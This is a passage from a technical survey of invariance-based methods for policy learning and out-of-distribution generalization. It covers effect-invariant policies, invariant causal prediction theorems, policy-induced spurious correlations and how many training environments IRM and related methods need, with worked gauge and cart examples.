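In simulations, Saengkyongam and colleagues used a task much like the gauge example, with several actions and a second variable that helps choose between them. They told the learner which variable was invariant and measured regret, which is how far a policy's reward falls short of the best possible in the same environment. As test environments moved further from the training ones, the worst regret of the policy that used both variables kept growing, while that of the invariant policy stayed bounded. In a separate experiment, the off-policy test usually accepted the right set, and it rejected the others more often as the sample grew from 1,000 to 81,000 records.

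They then used records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies widely between people. The policy chose a low, medium or high dose. They grouped 21 research centres into four environments, roughly by continent, then trained on three and tested on the fourth. The invariant policy did about as well as policies that ignored the environment labels, so there was no sign in these data that invariance was needed or that it reduced performance.

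For a harder test, the researchers removed two genetic factors from the records and added an artificial predictor that combined them. They multiplied the combination by a number that differed between environments, so the predictor measured a hidden variable on a changing scale. This time the invariant method earned more reward than both baselines in most test environments. It also nearly matched a version barred from using the artificial predictor, except in one environment, where the invariance test had failed to detect the instability using data from the other three. The method can therefore remove an unstable predictor from realistic data, but the only predictor shown to need removing was one the researchers had added.

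### When only the effect of the action is stable

Requiring the same distribution of reward in every environment can rule out useful policies. Suppose one harbour adds a bonus of 3 to the reward at every step, whatever the agent does. Then no set of variables predicts the reward the same way in both harbours, even though the bonus doesn't affect which action the agent should choose.

Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, therefore require only the effect of the action to stay the same. Choose any action a₀ as a baseline. For a set of variables S, the effect of action a in environment e is

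τ_e(x_S, a) = E_e[R | x_S, a] − E_e[R | x_S, a₀],

where both expectations assume that the agent always takes the stated action. The set is effect-invariant if τ_e is the same function in every environment. Equivalently, the expected reward can be written as

ψ(x_S, a) + ν(x_S, e).

The term ν can vary freely between environments, but it does not contain the action, so it cancels when the agent compares actions.

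In their introductory example, a treatment either is or is not given, and e is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other. The observed variable is X = eU + noise, where U is hidden, and the outcome is

Y = 2e + X + U + T(1 + X) + noise,

with T = 1 for treatment and T = 0 for none. All the noise terms and U have variance 1, so U averages ex/2 given X = x. This gives the following expected outcomes:

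| Environment | Without treatment | With treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 2 + 1.5x | 3 + 2.5x | 1 + x |
| e = −1 | −2 + 0.5x | −1 + 1.5x | 1 + x |

The outcome differs between environments no matter which variables we condition on, so full invariance fails. But the treatment effect is the same in both, so an agent in either environment should treat whenever x is above −1. On one simulated sample, a test of full invariance gave a p-value of 0.01 and a test of effect-invariance gave 0.64.

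Effect-invariance is weaker than the condition in *Invariant Policy Learning* but stronger than requiring the same best action everywhere. The difference shows in the gauge example with the reward x + aU:

| What must match at gains 1 and 2 | Position only | Position and gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | no preference at either gain | sign of g at both gains |
| Effect of choosing +1 instead of −1 | 0 at both gains | g at gain 1, 0.8g at gain 2 |
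| Distribution of reward for each action | same at both gains | differs |

Requiring only that the best action match across environments would allow the policy to use the gauge, while requiring that the actions' effects match excludes it. Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that agreement on the best action does not suffice for their guarantees, which resemble the earlier theorem. The best effect-invariant policy does at least as well as any constant action in a new environment. It also has the best worst-case advantage over the baseline action, provided that in some environment with the same distribution of observations, the agent can gain nothing from the remaining variables. Saengkyongam and colleagues acknowledge that without such an environment, dropping an unstable variable can discard information that would have helped in every environment.

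If the agent can collect a few rewards in the new environment, it need not give up all of this information. An extension of the method holds the invariant effect fixed and uses the new data only to estimate how the effect varies with the other variables. For example, an agent could learn how much to trust a new gauge.

### A trial of walking suggestions

Saengkyongam and colleagues applied the method to HeartSteps V1, a 42-day trial in which a phone app decided at random, up to five times a day, whether to suggest a walk. The reward was the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes. They treated each of 27 users as an environment, which makes a shared reward distribution implausible, since some people walk more than others with or without a suggestion.

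The tests supported this, since no set of variables passed the test of full invariance but five passed the test of effect-invariance. Every set that included how often the person used the app failed both tests, so the suggestions' effect on heavy and light users seems to have varied from person to person.

The researchers then trained policies on 26 users and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for every user. The effect-invariant policy beat a policy that used all the variables for 17 of the 27 users, and its mean and median were slightly better. If both policies were equally good, 17 or more wins would occur about 12% of the time. A test that also accounts for the sizes of the differences gave a p-value of 0.008, but it treats the 27 comparisons as independent, and any two of them share most of their training data. Because the trial was over, the rewards came from a linear model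 fitted to each user's data rather than from people responding to the new policy.

### Learning from demonstrations

In imitation learning, the learner has records of an expert's actions but no rewards. It can check whether the expert's actions relate to the observations in the same way in every environment, but not whether an action has the same effect in each.

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar took this approach in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2021). They assume that the expert acts on a latent structure that all environments share, while the observations also contain noise specific to each environment. Like MISA, their method separates the shared features from this noise, and it fits the imitation policy to the shared features. An imitator that matches the expert's actions in recorded situations can still drift into unfamiliar ones, so they also penalize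 actions that lead to observations unlike the expert's. They report good transfer to unseen environments in control and healthcare tasks.

The assumption about the expert is essential. Suppose the expert in the gauge example can feel the wind and always chooses the sign of the gust, but the records contain only the position and the gauge. The sign of the gauge matches the expert's action 75% of the time at gain 1, 85% at gain 2 and 25% at gain −1. An imitator restricted to stable relations has to drop the gauge, and it can do no better than guess from the position alone.

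Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, studies demonstrations in which the expert sees some of the variables missing from the records. The learner works from a fixed data set and uses the history of each trajectory to recover information about these hidden variables. Shao turns this into a problem of conditional moment restrictions, equations that require a model's errors to average zero given certain other variables. In the example of the expert who can feel the wind, history would help the learner only if the gusts lasted several steps and left traces in earlier observations.

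## Which differences between environments help, and where do they come from?

The methods so far take the training environments as given, but what they can find depends on how the environments differ. In the gauge example, suppose that the gauge's gain is either 1 in both environments or 1 in one and 2 in the other. The variance of the agent's position is likewise either 1 in both or 1 in one and 4 in the other. With unlimited data, invariant causal prediction (ICP) gives these results:

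| Difference between environments | Sets that pass the test | ICP returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | all four | nothing |
| Gain only | empty set, {position} | nothing |
| Position variance only | {position}, {position, gauge} | position |
| Both | {position} | position |

If only the gain differs, the reward still has variance 2 in both environments, so the empty set passes. If only the position's variance differs, the empty set fails, but {position, gauge} passes, because the gauge's best weight is the same in every environment when its gain is constant.

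Invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs the gain to change between environments. If the gain never changes, a single predictor that uses the gauge is optimal in every training environment, so IRM keeps the gauge, however much the position varies.

### Interventions that reveal the causes

Peters and colleagues prove two theorems about when ICP can identify every direct cause of a target. Both assume linear relations, Gaussian noise and no hidden variables, and both include an undisturbed environment for comparison. Theorem 2 gives three conditions, any one of which is enough:

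- For each variable other than the target, some environment fixes that variable alone, at a value different from its usual mean.
- For each variable other than the target, some environment rescales or shifts the noise of that variable alone.
- A single second environment rescales or shifts the noise of all these variables at once, each by its own independent random amount.

With ten variables besides the target, intervening on each variable separately requires eleven environments, including one with no intervention, while changing all ten at once requires only two. The simultaneous approach also allows the relations among the other variables to change, as long as the target still depends on its causes in the same way.

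The requirement about the mean excludes some unlucky cancellations. Suppose that X₂ = −X₁ + noise and Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₁ and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. In the undisturbed environment, X₁ cancels out of Y and leaves two noise terms, with a total variance of 2. Fixing X₁ at 0 doesn't change Y. Fixing X₂ at 0 leaves X₁ plus one noise term, which again has variance 2. Y has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP selects no variables. Fixing X₂ at 5 instead would shift the mean of Y, and the empty set would fail.

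Theorem 3 shows that intervening on one of the target's parents is enough to identify all of them if all the others directly influence that parent, except for coincidental values of the coefficients. For example, let X₂ = X₁ + noise and Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, again with variances of 1. The table compares raising the variance of X₂'s noise to 4 with raising the variance of X₁ to 4.

| Predictors | Undisturbed | More noise in X₂ | More variance in X₁ |
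|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 6 | residual variance 9 | residual variance 18 |
| X₁ | weight 2, residual variance 2 | weight 2, residual variance 5 | weight 2, residual variance 2 |
| X₂ | weight 1.5, residual variance 1.5 | weight 1.2, residual variance 1.8 | weight 1.8, residual variance 1.8 |
| X₁ and X₂ | weights 1 and 1, residual variance 1 | weights 1 and 1, residual variance 1 | weights 1 and 1, residual variance 1 |

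If the second environment has more noise in X₂, only {X₁, X₂} passes and ICP returns both causes. If it has more variance in X₁ instead, {X₁} passes too, so ICP returns X₁ and misses X₂.

Theorem 3 is less useful for an agent's state. When a reward has several parents, the theorem requires arrows between them, but Zhang and colleagues rule these out by assuming that variables do not influence each other within a time step.

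We learn much less from intervening on an effect of the target. The intervention cannot change the target or anything that influences it, so any set that passed before, including the empty set, still passes if it contains neither the effect nor anything downstream of it. As Peters and colleagues put it, such interventions only rule out the affected variables as parents. Changing the gauge's gain has the same limitation, although the gauge is an effect of the gust and not of the reward.

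### Why block structure gets in the way

A block MDP allows only the uninformative kind of change. In a technical note, Zhang and colleagues require that interventions "only occur outside of the causal ancestors of the reward", since otherwise the environments would have different latent dynamics. But their Proposition 1, on finding those ancestors, applies Theorem 2 of Peters and colleagues to each ancestor, which requires interventions on every variable except the current target. When the target is the reward, those variables include all of its ancestors, where the note rules out interventions.

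The two papers' conditions therefore contradict each other if interventions are the only source of variation. Theorem 2's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so proving that ICP fails requires a direct argument. Suppose that every environment has the same distribution of starting states, and that the agent follows the same policy in each, based only on the latent state. The transition probabilities are also the same, so at every step the latent state and the reward have the same distribution in all environments. The empty set therefore passes the test for the reward, and ICP selects no variables. Linear MISA then ends with an empty state, however many environments and however much data it has.

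The linear experiment by Zhang and colleagues avoided this outcome only because its environments also changed the noise of the causes, which breaks the rule in the technical note.

### Varying the state without changing its dynamics

The environments have to share the probabilities of rewards and next states, but ICP allows them to differ in how often each state occurs. A designer can therefore start episodes from different states. In data from the first step of each episode, a wider spread of starting positions acts as a noise intervention on the position without changing how the agent moves afterwards.

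The effect of the starting state may fade quickly. Suppose a cart's next velocity is 0.9 times its current velocity plus a random push with variance 0.19. The velocity's long-run variance is then 0.19/(1 − 0.81) = 1. If episodes start with a velocity variance of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, the gap is multiplied by 0.81 at each step. The larger variance falls to 1.36 after 10 steps and 1.04 after 20. Averaged over a 200-step episode, it is only 1.08, so the designer should use short episodes or analyse the early steps separately.

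Using different behaviour policies can keep the environments different. If the agent pushes twice as hard in the second environment, the push has variance 0.76 and the velocity settles at a variance of 4. But the analyst must then include the push among ICP's candidate predictors. Otherwise the push becomes part of the noise in the next velocity, the noise variance differs between the environments by a factor of four, and ICP rejects the true set of causes. If relevant variables are hidden, the action can also carry information about them, as when a policy follows the gauge. The reweighting in *Invariant Policy Learning* addresses that problem.

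A designer can only choose starting values for variables that someone can set, and a policy can only vary what its actions influence, so neither would change the weather for a real boat.

Varying the state also creates a problem for nonlinear MISA, whose code matching can erase parts of the state that occur more often in one environment than in another. Linear MISA, by contrast, fails if each state occurs equally often in all environments, so the two versions need opposite kinds of data.

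### Variation from simulators

Many of these changes are easy to make in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues used one to recolour the background, move the camera and rescale a copied state variable. A simulator can also reset an episode to an arbitrary state, which is often impossible with a physical robot.

In each of these experiments, however, the researchers varied a feature they already knew to be irrelevant. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, describe the difficulty as a paradox. People need suitable environments to find out which correlations are spurious, but they must already know this to design those environments.

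A feature that nobody thinks to vary can stay in the state unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a variable that is constant in every training environment. In the machine example, suppose the lamp is always green during training. A description that includes the lamp then satisfies both the reward and transition conditions in all training environments. If the lamp flickers at random in a new factory, the transition condition fails across the old and new environments, because the same description now leads to different lamp colours.

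How strongly a designer varies a feature also matters. With gauge gains of 1 and 2, pooled training gives the gauge a weight of 0.43. If the simulator reverses the gauge in half the episodes, the gains are 1 and −1 and their average is 0. The formula for the pooled weight then gives 0/(1 + 1) = 0, so ordinary pooled training drops the gauge without needing environment labels.

### Correlations created by the agent's policy

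Changing the scenery cannot expose a correlation that the agent's own behaviour creates. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates such a correlation in a maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can remember it. It then has to travel right and choose the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step.

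A trained agent might always take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still choose the correct goal. Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and then tested them in a maze with a patch of ice that makes them slip from one path to the other. Average return over ten trials dropped because the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. An agent could follow the same routes in the original maze, so the ice did not create an impossible situation.

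The explanation from Suau and colleagues uses a weaker form of the model-irrelevance conditions, in which the reward and transition conditions must hold only for states that the policy visits and actions that it takes. They prove that a description never needs more variables to meet this weaker form than to meet the original, and sometimes needs fewer. In the maze, an agent that may go anywhere needs the signal and its location. An agent that keeps to the two habitual paths needs only its location once it has taken the first step, and one that never moves needs no variables.

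This can cause invariance methods to keep a spurious feature. Suppose the agent trains in two mazes with different wallpaper and learns the same two paths in both. Its location predicts the reward in the same way in each maze, so an invariance test accepts a state that includes the location but omits the signal. Adding a hundred more wallpapers would not help, because the agent's routes have to differ between environments. Different starting states or behaviour policies can produce different routes.

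In *Breaking Habits*, Suau gives an example in which changing only the starting state exposes the habit. An agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It sees its location, numbered 0 to 6, and whether it has the key. Training always starts at location 2, so an agent that reaches location 6, beside the door, usually has the key. If an episode starts at location 6 instead, an agent that relies only on its location goes straight to the door without the key and earns no reward for opening it.

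Random behaviour during training does not remove this correlation. Even when the agent chooses left and right with equal probability, it has the key on 83.2% of its visits to location 6. Data from several past policies covers a broader range of routes, so Suau considers the problem worse for methods that learn only from the current policy.

Suau also finds that a common ingredient of such methods reduces the problem. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each action the agent tried, in proportion to a score. The score can be the action's Q-value, which is the expected return after taking it, or its advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average return for that state. If the agent's description of the state contains only its location, that average mixes cases with and without the key. The scores for moving right at location 6 are as follows:

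| Probability of choosing the best action | Visits with the key | Q-value with key | Q-value without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, moving right with the key gets the same large positive score no matter how often it happens, and moving right without the key gets no negative score to offset it. With advantages, the common success has little influence and the rare mistake has a lot. Suau proves that the advantage of a state and action equals

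(1 − P) · (Q − Q_other),

where P is the probability of that state and action given the agent's description, Q is its Q-value, and Q_other is the average Q-value of the other possibilities with the same description. In the first row, having the key and moving right has probability 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416, and the other possibilities average 0.477. The advantage is therefore 0.584 × 0.523 ≈ 0.305.

With unlimited data, Q-values and advantages produce the same average update. They differ in practice because a batch of training data may contain no visits to location 6 without the key. Updates based on Q-values then keep strengthening the habit, while updates based on advantages barely change it.

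Suau tested this in three small grid worlds with ten random seeds each. PPO agents that used advantages did well in both the training worlds and the altered versions, while agents that used Q-values did poorly in the altered versions. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, gave similar results. Many implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the benefit. Suau suggests that this explains why PPO failed in the earlier maze experiment. Larger batches helped agents that used Q-values in two of the worlds but had little effect in the icy maze.

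Suau and colleagues designed all three worlds to produce the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. Advantages only reweight what the agent experiences, so an agent that never reaches the door without the key cannot learn what happens in that case. Advantages would not remove the gauge either, because the link between the gauge and the gust does not come from the agent's policy.

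### Data without environment labels

Sometimes the data already contain the variation, but nobody recorded which environment each data point came from. Peters and colleagues allow an analyst to create environments by splitting the data on another variable that the target does not influence, such as something that happened before the target. ICP's guarantee against wrong inclusions still holds, but Peters and colleagues leave open whether such a split will identify the causes.

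One option is to split an agent's log by stage of training. The stage precedes the reward, and the agent's policy changes between stages, so it visits different states. The cautions about including actions and about hidden variables also apply here. Splitting by the reward itself would be a mistake. In the gauge example, the gust at any position tends to be stronger in high-reward data than in low-reward data, so even the true set {position} would fail the test.

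Other methods try to infer the environments from the inputs and the target alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their counterexample has a label and two features, here called shape and colour. It compares two ways of generating the data, each with two environments of equal size. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

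| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Process A: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Process B: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Process B: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Shape is the invariant feature in process A, and colour is the invariant feature in process B. Within each environment of either process, whether shape matches the label is independent of whether colour does. So both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the pooled data under either process, and each of the other combinations of match and mismatch also has the same frequency under both. Pooled data therefore cannot distinguish the two processes, however much there is, but environment labels would. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pooled distribution, a different process in which at least one of the spurious features is invariant could have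 produced the same data.

They then tested the example with images of digits. Process A corresponds to Colored MNIST. For process B, they made a new version in which colour is the invariant feature. In each test set, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, one of the methods they tested, first trains an ordinary model and uses it to infer environments, then looks for features that are invariant across them. Test accuracies were:

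| Method | Shape invariant | Colour invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, without labels | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the invariant feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL works when the ordinary model relies mainly on the spurious feature. Colour is the better predictor in both pooled data sets, so the ordinary model relies on it. EIIL then moves away from colour, which is right in the first task but wrong in the second. Its success on Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence that it can discover invariant features elsewhere.

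The theorem covers data that contain only inputs and labels. An agent's log usually contains more, such as the date, the episode number and which robot produced each record. Lin and colleagues use information of this kind in their own method, ZIN. It has two parts that work against each other:

1. A partition function assigns each record to one of K environments using only the extra information. It tries to make the invariance penalty large.
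2. An encoder and a shared predictor try to keep both the prediction error and the penalty small.

The penalty measures how much the error would fall if each environment had its own predictor instead of the shared one.

Suppose someone replaces the gauge halfway through a long log, which changes the gain from 1 to 2. If the extra information is the date, ZIN can split the log at the replacement. A predictor that uses both position and gauge then has an average squared error of 0.357 and a penalty of 0.007, while one that uses only position has an error of 1 and no penalty. The penalty's weight must exceed 90 before ZIN drops the gauge, because the best predictors for gains of 1 and 2 are so similar. If the extra information were instead the operator's name, and each operator used both gauges equally often, every split would contain the same mixture of gains, so the penalty would be zero and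 ZIN would keep the gauge.

Lin and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions on the extra information for finding the invariant features in their setting. They report that ZIN outperforms EIIL and comes close to IRM with the true environment labels.

### Learning which environments to create

Matymov and colleagues try to avoid their paradox by generating environments instead of inferring them. The designer specifies a family of changes, such as rotating an image by some angle, and training determines how often each change is applied. The approach works with several objectives, including IRM. An additional term keeps the learned distribution of changes close to a broad starting distribution.

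On Colored MNIST, the adaptive version of IRM reached a test accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 66.8% for IRM with the usual two environments. The adaptive version came to favour environments in which colour matches the label about 65% of the time, less often than in either of the usual training environments. Shape matches the label 75% of the time, so it predicts the label better than colour does in those environments, and even ordinary training would rely on shape. The improvement may therefore come largely from weakening the spurious correlation. IRM reached almost the same accuracy, 72.2%, with two hand-picked environments in which colour matches the label 80% and 20% of the time. When the data from those two are pooled, colour carries no information about the label.

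On rotated digits, worst-case accuracy rose from 65.8% with ordinary IRM to 94.2% with the adaptive version. But ordinary IRM saw only two angles in training, while the adaptive version could generate all five angles used in the test. The comparison therefore shows that seeing more angles helps, but it provides little evidence about whether the method chose them well.

In a third task, Waterbirds, a classifier must tell water birds from land birds when the background usually matches the bird. The fairest comparison is with GroupDRO, which minimizes error on the worst group and requires group labels. The adaptive version raised worst-group accuracy from 86.0% to 87.8% with the larger of two networks, but both versions scored 78.0% with the smaller one.

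ZIN chooses environments that make the invariance penalty large, but the objective that Matymov and colleagues write down minimises the penalty over both the environments and the model. This could favour environments that are too easy, and only the term that preserves variety counteracts this. When they removed that term, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 67.5%, close to that of ordinary IRM.

All of these experiments concern image classification, and the designer still has to specify the family of changes. For an agent in a simulator, that family would be whatever the simulator can alter, and any feature it can't alter would stay constant across environments, like the green lamp.

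## How many training environments are needed?

The number of environments needed ranges from one to thousands, depending on what the agent observes and how the method uses it. One is enough if the observation lists every relevant variable and those variables vary freely. A method that has to learn its own representation usually needs more, because it can combine spurious features in ways that look stable in a few environments but fail in a new one.

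### When one environment is enough

Suppose that the data from a single environment meet three conditions:

- No variable that affects the reward or the next observation is hidden.
- Causes come before effects. The current observation and action influence the reward and the next observation, never the reverse, and the variables within one observation don't influence each other.
- The variables vary freely. For each variable, the data contain cases in which it takes different values while the action and all the other variables stay the same.

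A variable is then a direct cause of the reward exactly when it helps predict the reward even after we know the action and all the other variables. If the variable is not a direct cause, the reward depends only on things we already know, plus noise, so the variable adds nothing to the prediction. If it is a direct cause, the reward changes with it for at least some fixed values of the others, and the data contain such cases because the variables vary freely.

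The same test, applied to each variable of the next observation, finds that variable's direct causes. The backward search of linear MISA can therefore run on one environment, using this test instead of invariant causal prediction (ICP). In the earlier cart example, suppose the camera's brightness has some noise of its own. Regressing the reward on position, velocity and brightness gives weights of 1, 0 and 0. The weights are 1, 1 and 0 for the next position, and 0, 0.9 and 0 for the next velocity. The search keeps position and velocity and drops brightness. Pfister and colleagues describe this use of ordinary regression for time series.

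Zhang and colleagues already make most of these assumptions for Theorem 1. The test above can succeed with just one of their environments, even when linear MISA returns an empty state because the environments share their starting states and policy.

Each condition can fail, and hidden variables cause the worst errors. With a single gauge of gain 1, the reading still helps predict the reward once we know the position, with a weight of 0.5, because it carries information about the hidden gust. The test therefore wrongly identifies the gauge as a cause, and more data make this error more certain.

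The data lack the variation the test needs when one variable determines another. Suppose the cart's observation contains the velocity and a second feature equal to twice the velocity. Each is redundant once we know the other, so the test drops both. Adding an environment where the second feature equals the velocity solves the problem, even without environment labels. The second feature no longer determines the velocity in the pooled data, so the test keeps the velocity and drops the second feature. A constant feature is a more extreme case. When Zhang and colleagues trained MISA on one environment with a single background colour, the data could not show that the colour was irrelevant. An agent's habits can also restrict variation, for example if it never reaches the door without the key.

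Careless logging can put events in the wrong order. If a log pairs each reward with the frame shown after it, the change in the scoreboard predicts the reward perfectly, and the test selects that change as a cause of the reward when it is actually an effect.

Images have no list of variables to test, so a method must learn which combinations of pixels to use. The number of environments needed then depends on how many combinations it could choose from.

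### Two gauges, two environments

The gauge example shows the difficulty once it has a second gauge. The reward is still R = x + U, where x is the position and U is the hidden gust with variance 1. The readings are now

g₁ = c₁U + N₁ and g₂ = c₂U + N₂,

and both noise terms have variance 1. In the first training environment the gains (c₁, c₂) are (1, 0), so only the first gauge works. In the second they are (0, 1), so only the second works.

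Neither gauge is stable on its own, but their sum is. In both environments it equals U + N₁ + N₂, which has variance 3 and covariance 1 with the gust. Its best coefficient is therefore 1/3 both times, and using it cuts the expected squared error from 1 to 2/3. For other gains, the predictor x + (g₁ + g₂)/3 has the error

(1 − (c₁ + c₂)/3)² + 2/9.

| Gains of the two gauges | Squared error using the sum | Squared error without the gauges |
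|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) (training) | 0.67 | 1 |
| (0, 1) (training) | 0.67 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.33 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 1.22 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 3 | 1 |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) cannot detect the problem from these two environments. A code that contains the position and the sum has one predictor that is best in both environments, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. Pooled training produces the same predictor. This predictor has the lowest possible total training error and no invariance penalty, so it minimizes IRM's practical objective, IRMv1, for any penalty weight.

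On the same data, ICP is more conservative than IRM, which chooses the most accurate invariant predictor. ICP keeps only the variables that appear in every set it accepts. If the designer supplied the sum as a variable, ICP would accept both {position} and {position, sum}, so it would leave out the sum.

A third environment with gains (−1, 0) settles the matter. Take any combination v₁g₁ + v₂g₂. Its best coefficient is

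v₁ / (2v₁² + v₂²) in the first environment,

v₂ / (v₁² + 2v₂²) in the second, and

−v₁ / (2v₁² + v₂²) in the third.

The first and third agree only if v₁ is zero, which makes both of them zero. The second then matches them only if v₂ is also zero, which rules out every combination of the gauges. If the position has variance 1, a similar calculation rules out codes that combine the position and the gauges into one number.

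The third environment helps only if its gains do not add up to 1. With gains of (0.5, 0.5) or (2, −1), for example, the sum would again be U + N₁ + N₂, so its coefficient would stay at 1/3 and the environment would rule out nothing. Gains of (0.5, 0.6) would be enough in principle, but they move the coefficient only from 0.333 to 0.343, a difference too small to detect in a small data set. The theorems below avoid this difficulty by assuming unlimited data from each environment.

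### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues give a general count of training environments in Theorem 9. The target is Y = Z₁ · γ + ε, where Z₁ contains the stable variables and ε is noise with mean zero, independent of Z₁. The learner receives X, a vector of d numbers that is a linear mixture of Z₁ and some unstable variables Z₂, and Z₁ must be recoverable from X. The encoder is a matrix Φ of rank r, meaning its output contains r independent numbers.

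The theorem applies if at least d − r + d/r training environments "lie in linear general position of degree r". The definition of that phrase has two parts:

- The number of training environments is greater than d − r + d/r.
- For every non-zero vector x with d entries, the vectors E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε], one for each training environment e, span a space of dimension greater than d − r.

The theorem uses "at least" where the definition uses "greater than", and the stricter condition applies because the theorem relies on the definition. The second part excludes environments that repeat one another. For example, randomly splitting one data set into ten parts still gives only one environment. When both parts hold, a predictor built on Φ that satisfies IRM's constraint in training also satisfies it in every other environment the model allows.

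With d = 10, the formula gives 19 for r = 1, 7 for r = 5 and about 2.1 for r = 9, so the theorem requires 20, 8 and 3 environments. Encoders that discard less need fewer environments. In the two-gauge example, d is 3 and an encoder that keeps only the position has rank 1. The formula gives 5, so the theorem requires 6 environments, although 3 are enough.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and note that two environments often sufficed in their experiments. Colour is the only spurious feature in Colored MNIST, so even two environments outnumber the spurious features. Their regression simulations are stronger evidence that a few environments can be enough, since IRM estimated the causal weights well from three environments despite ten non-causal variables. But those environments differed only in one number, the noise level, so the non-causal variables, unlike the two gauges,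 could not change independently of each other.

The theorem does not cover what happens with fewer environments than it requires. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) answer this question for a model of classification. They also object that Arjovsky and colleagues never show that IRM's objective leads to an encoder of the required rank, and that the number of environments required grows with the size of the raw input. For example, encoding an 84-by-84-pixel greyscale image as ten numbers would require more than 7,751 environments.

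In their model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean yμ_c and the same variance everywhere. The spurious features are Gaussian with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the environment e. The learner sees a mixture of the two kinds. Let d_s be the number of spurious dimensions, which is how many numbers it takes to describe the spurious features. If the mixture and the encoder are both linear, the results are as follows:

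- With more than d_s environments, every encoder that satisfies IRM's constraint and gives a non-trivial classifier ignores the spurious features, apart from coincidental choices of the means and variances.
- With d_s environments or fewer, and linearly independent means μ_e, some encoder satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower error in training than the best invariant predictor.

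In the second case, the best solution of IRM's own problem is therefore the wrong one, and better optimization cannot help.

The proof generalizes the sum of the two gauges. Look for a direction p in the space of spurious features such that

p · μ_e = σ_e² m in every training environment,

with the same number m each time. If p has length 1, the feature p · z has mean yσ_e²m and variance σ_e². The best weight on a Gaussian feature of this kind is twice its mean for y = 1, divided by its variance, which is 2m in every environment. Each environment adds one equation, and p has d_s unknown entries, so a solution exists as long as the environments do not outnumber the spurious dimensions.

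Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a classifier using only spurious features can satisfy the invariance constraint and still beat the best invariant predictor in training. This happens in environments where σ_e m exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, the strength of the invariant features relative to their noise, if the labels are not too unbalanced. In their toy calculations, such classifiers disappeared only when the number of environments approached the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones.

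They checked the threshold with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. On data like the training data, a classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy with the invariant features alone and 99.8% with the spurious ones as well. They then reversed the correlation between the spurious features and the label. With fewer than seven training environments, IRM usually did about as badly as pooled training, and with seven or more it came close to the best invariant predictor. A few runs succeeded with exactly six, possibly because the misleading solution is then a single point that the optimizer can miss. IRM was also unstable, often collapsing to the pooled solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty weight and the learning rate.

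Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real data to have far more spurious dimensions than training environments, so most uses of linear IRM would fall below the threshold. With nonlinear encoders, no comparable number of environments is known to keep IRM from failing, unless they cover nearly all the possibilities.

### Methods that need fewer

IRM uses only the average target given the code. Two later methods use the means and covariances of the features for each label, which can be computed from the same data.

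Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, keep the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues but find the invariant features directly. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

1. Compute the average observation with label +1 in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which these averages differ, using principal component analysis.
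3. Discard those directions and keep the ones in which the averages are all equal.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

In this model, the averages can differ between environments only because of spurious features. Suppose there is one invariant feature with average 1 and two spurious features with averages (1, 0) in the first environment and (0, 1) in the second. The difference between the two environments' averages is (0, −1, 1). This shows that the difference between the spurious features varies, but their sum averages 1 in both environments and still looks invariant. In a third environment with spurious averages (−1, 0), the sum averages −1, so it no longer looks invariant. In general, d_s + 1 environments provide the d_s independent differences needed.

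Wang and colleagues' second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares covariances instead. All the spurious features share the variance σ_e², while the variance of the invariant features is the same in every environment. Subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from another's therefore cancels the invariant part and reveals all the spurious directions at once. Two environments are enough for any number of spurious dimensions, as long as σ_e² differs between them.

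That small number of environments is not enough if a spurious feature has the same variance in all of them. In the example with two spurious features, suppose the first has variance 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, while the second has variance 1 in both. The difference of the covariances reveals only the first, so ISR-Cov would keep the second as if it were invariant. Both algorithms also require the number of invariant dimensions to keep, which can be given or estimated.

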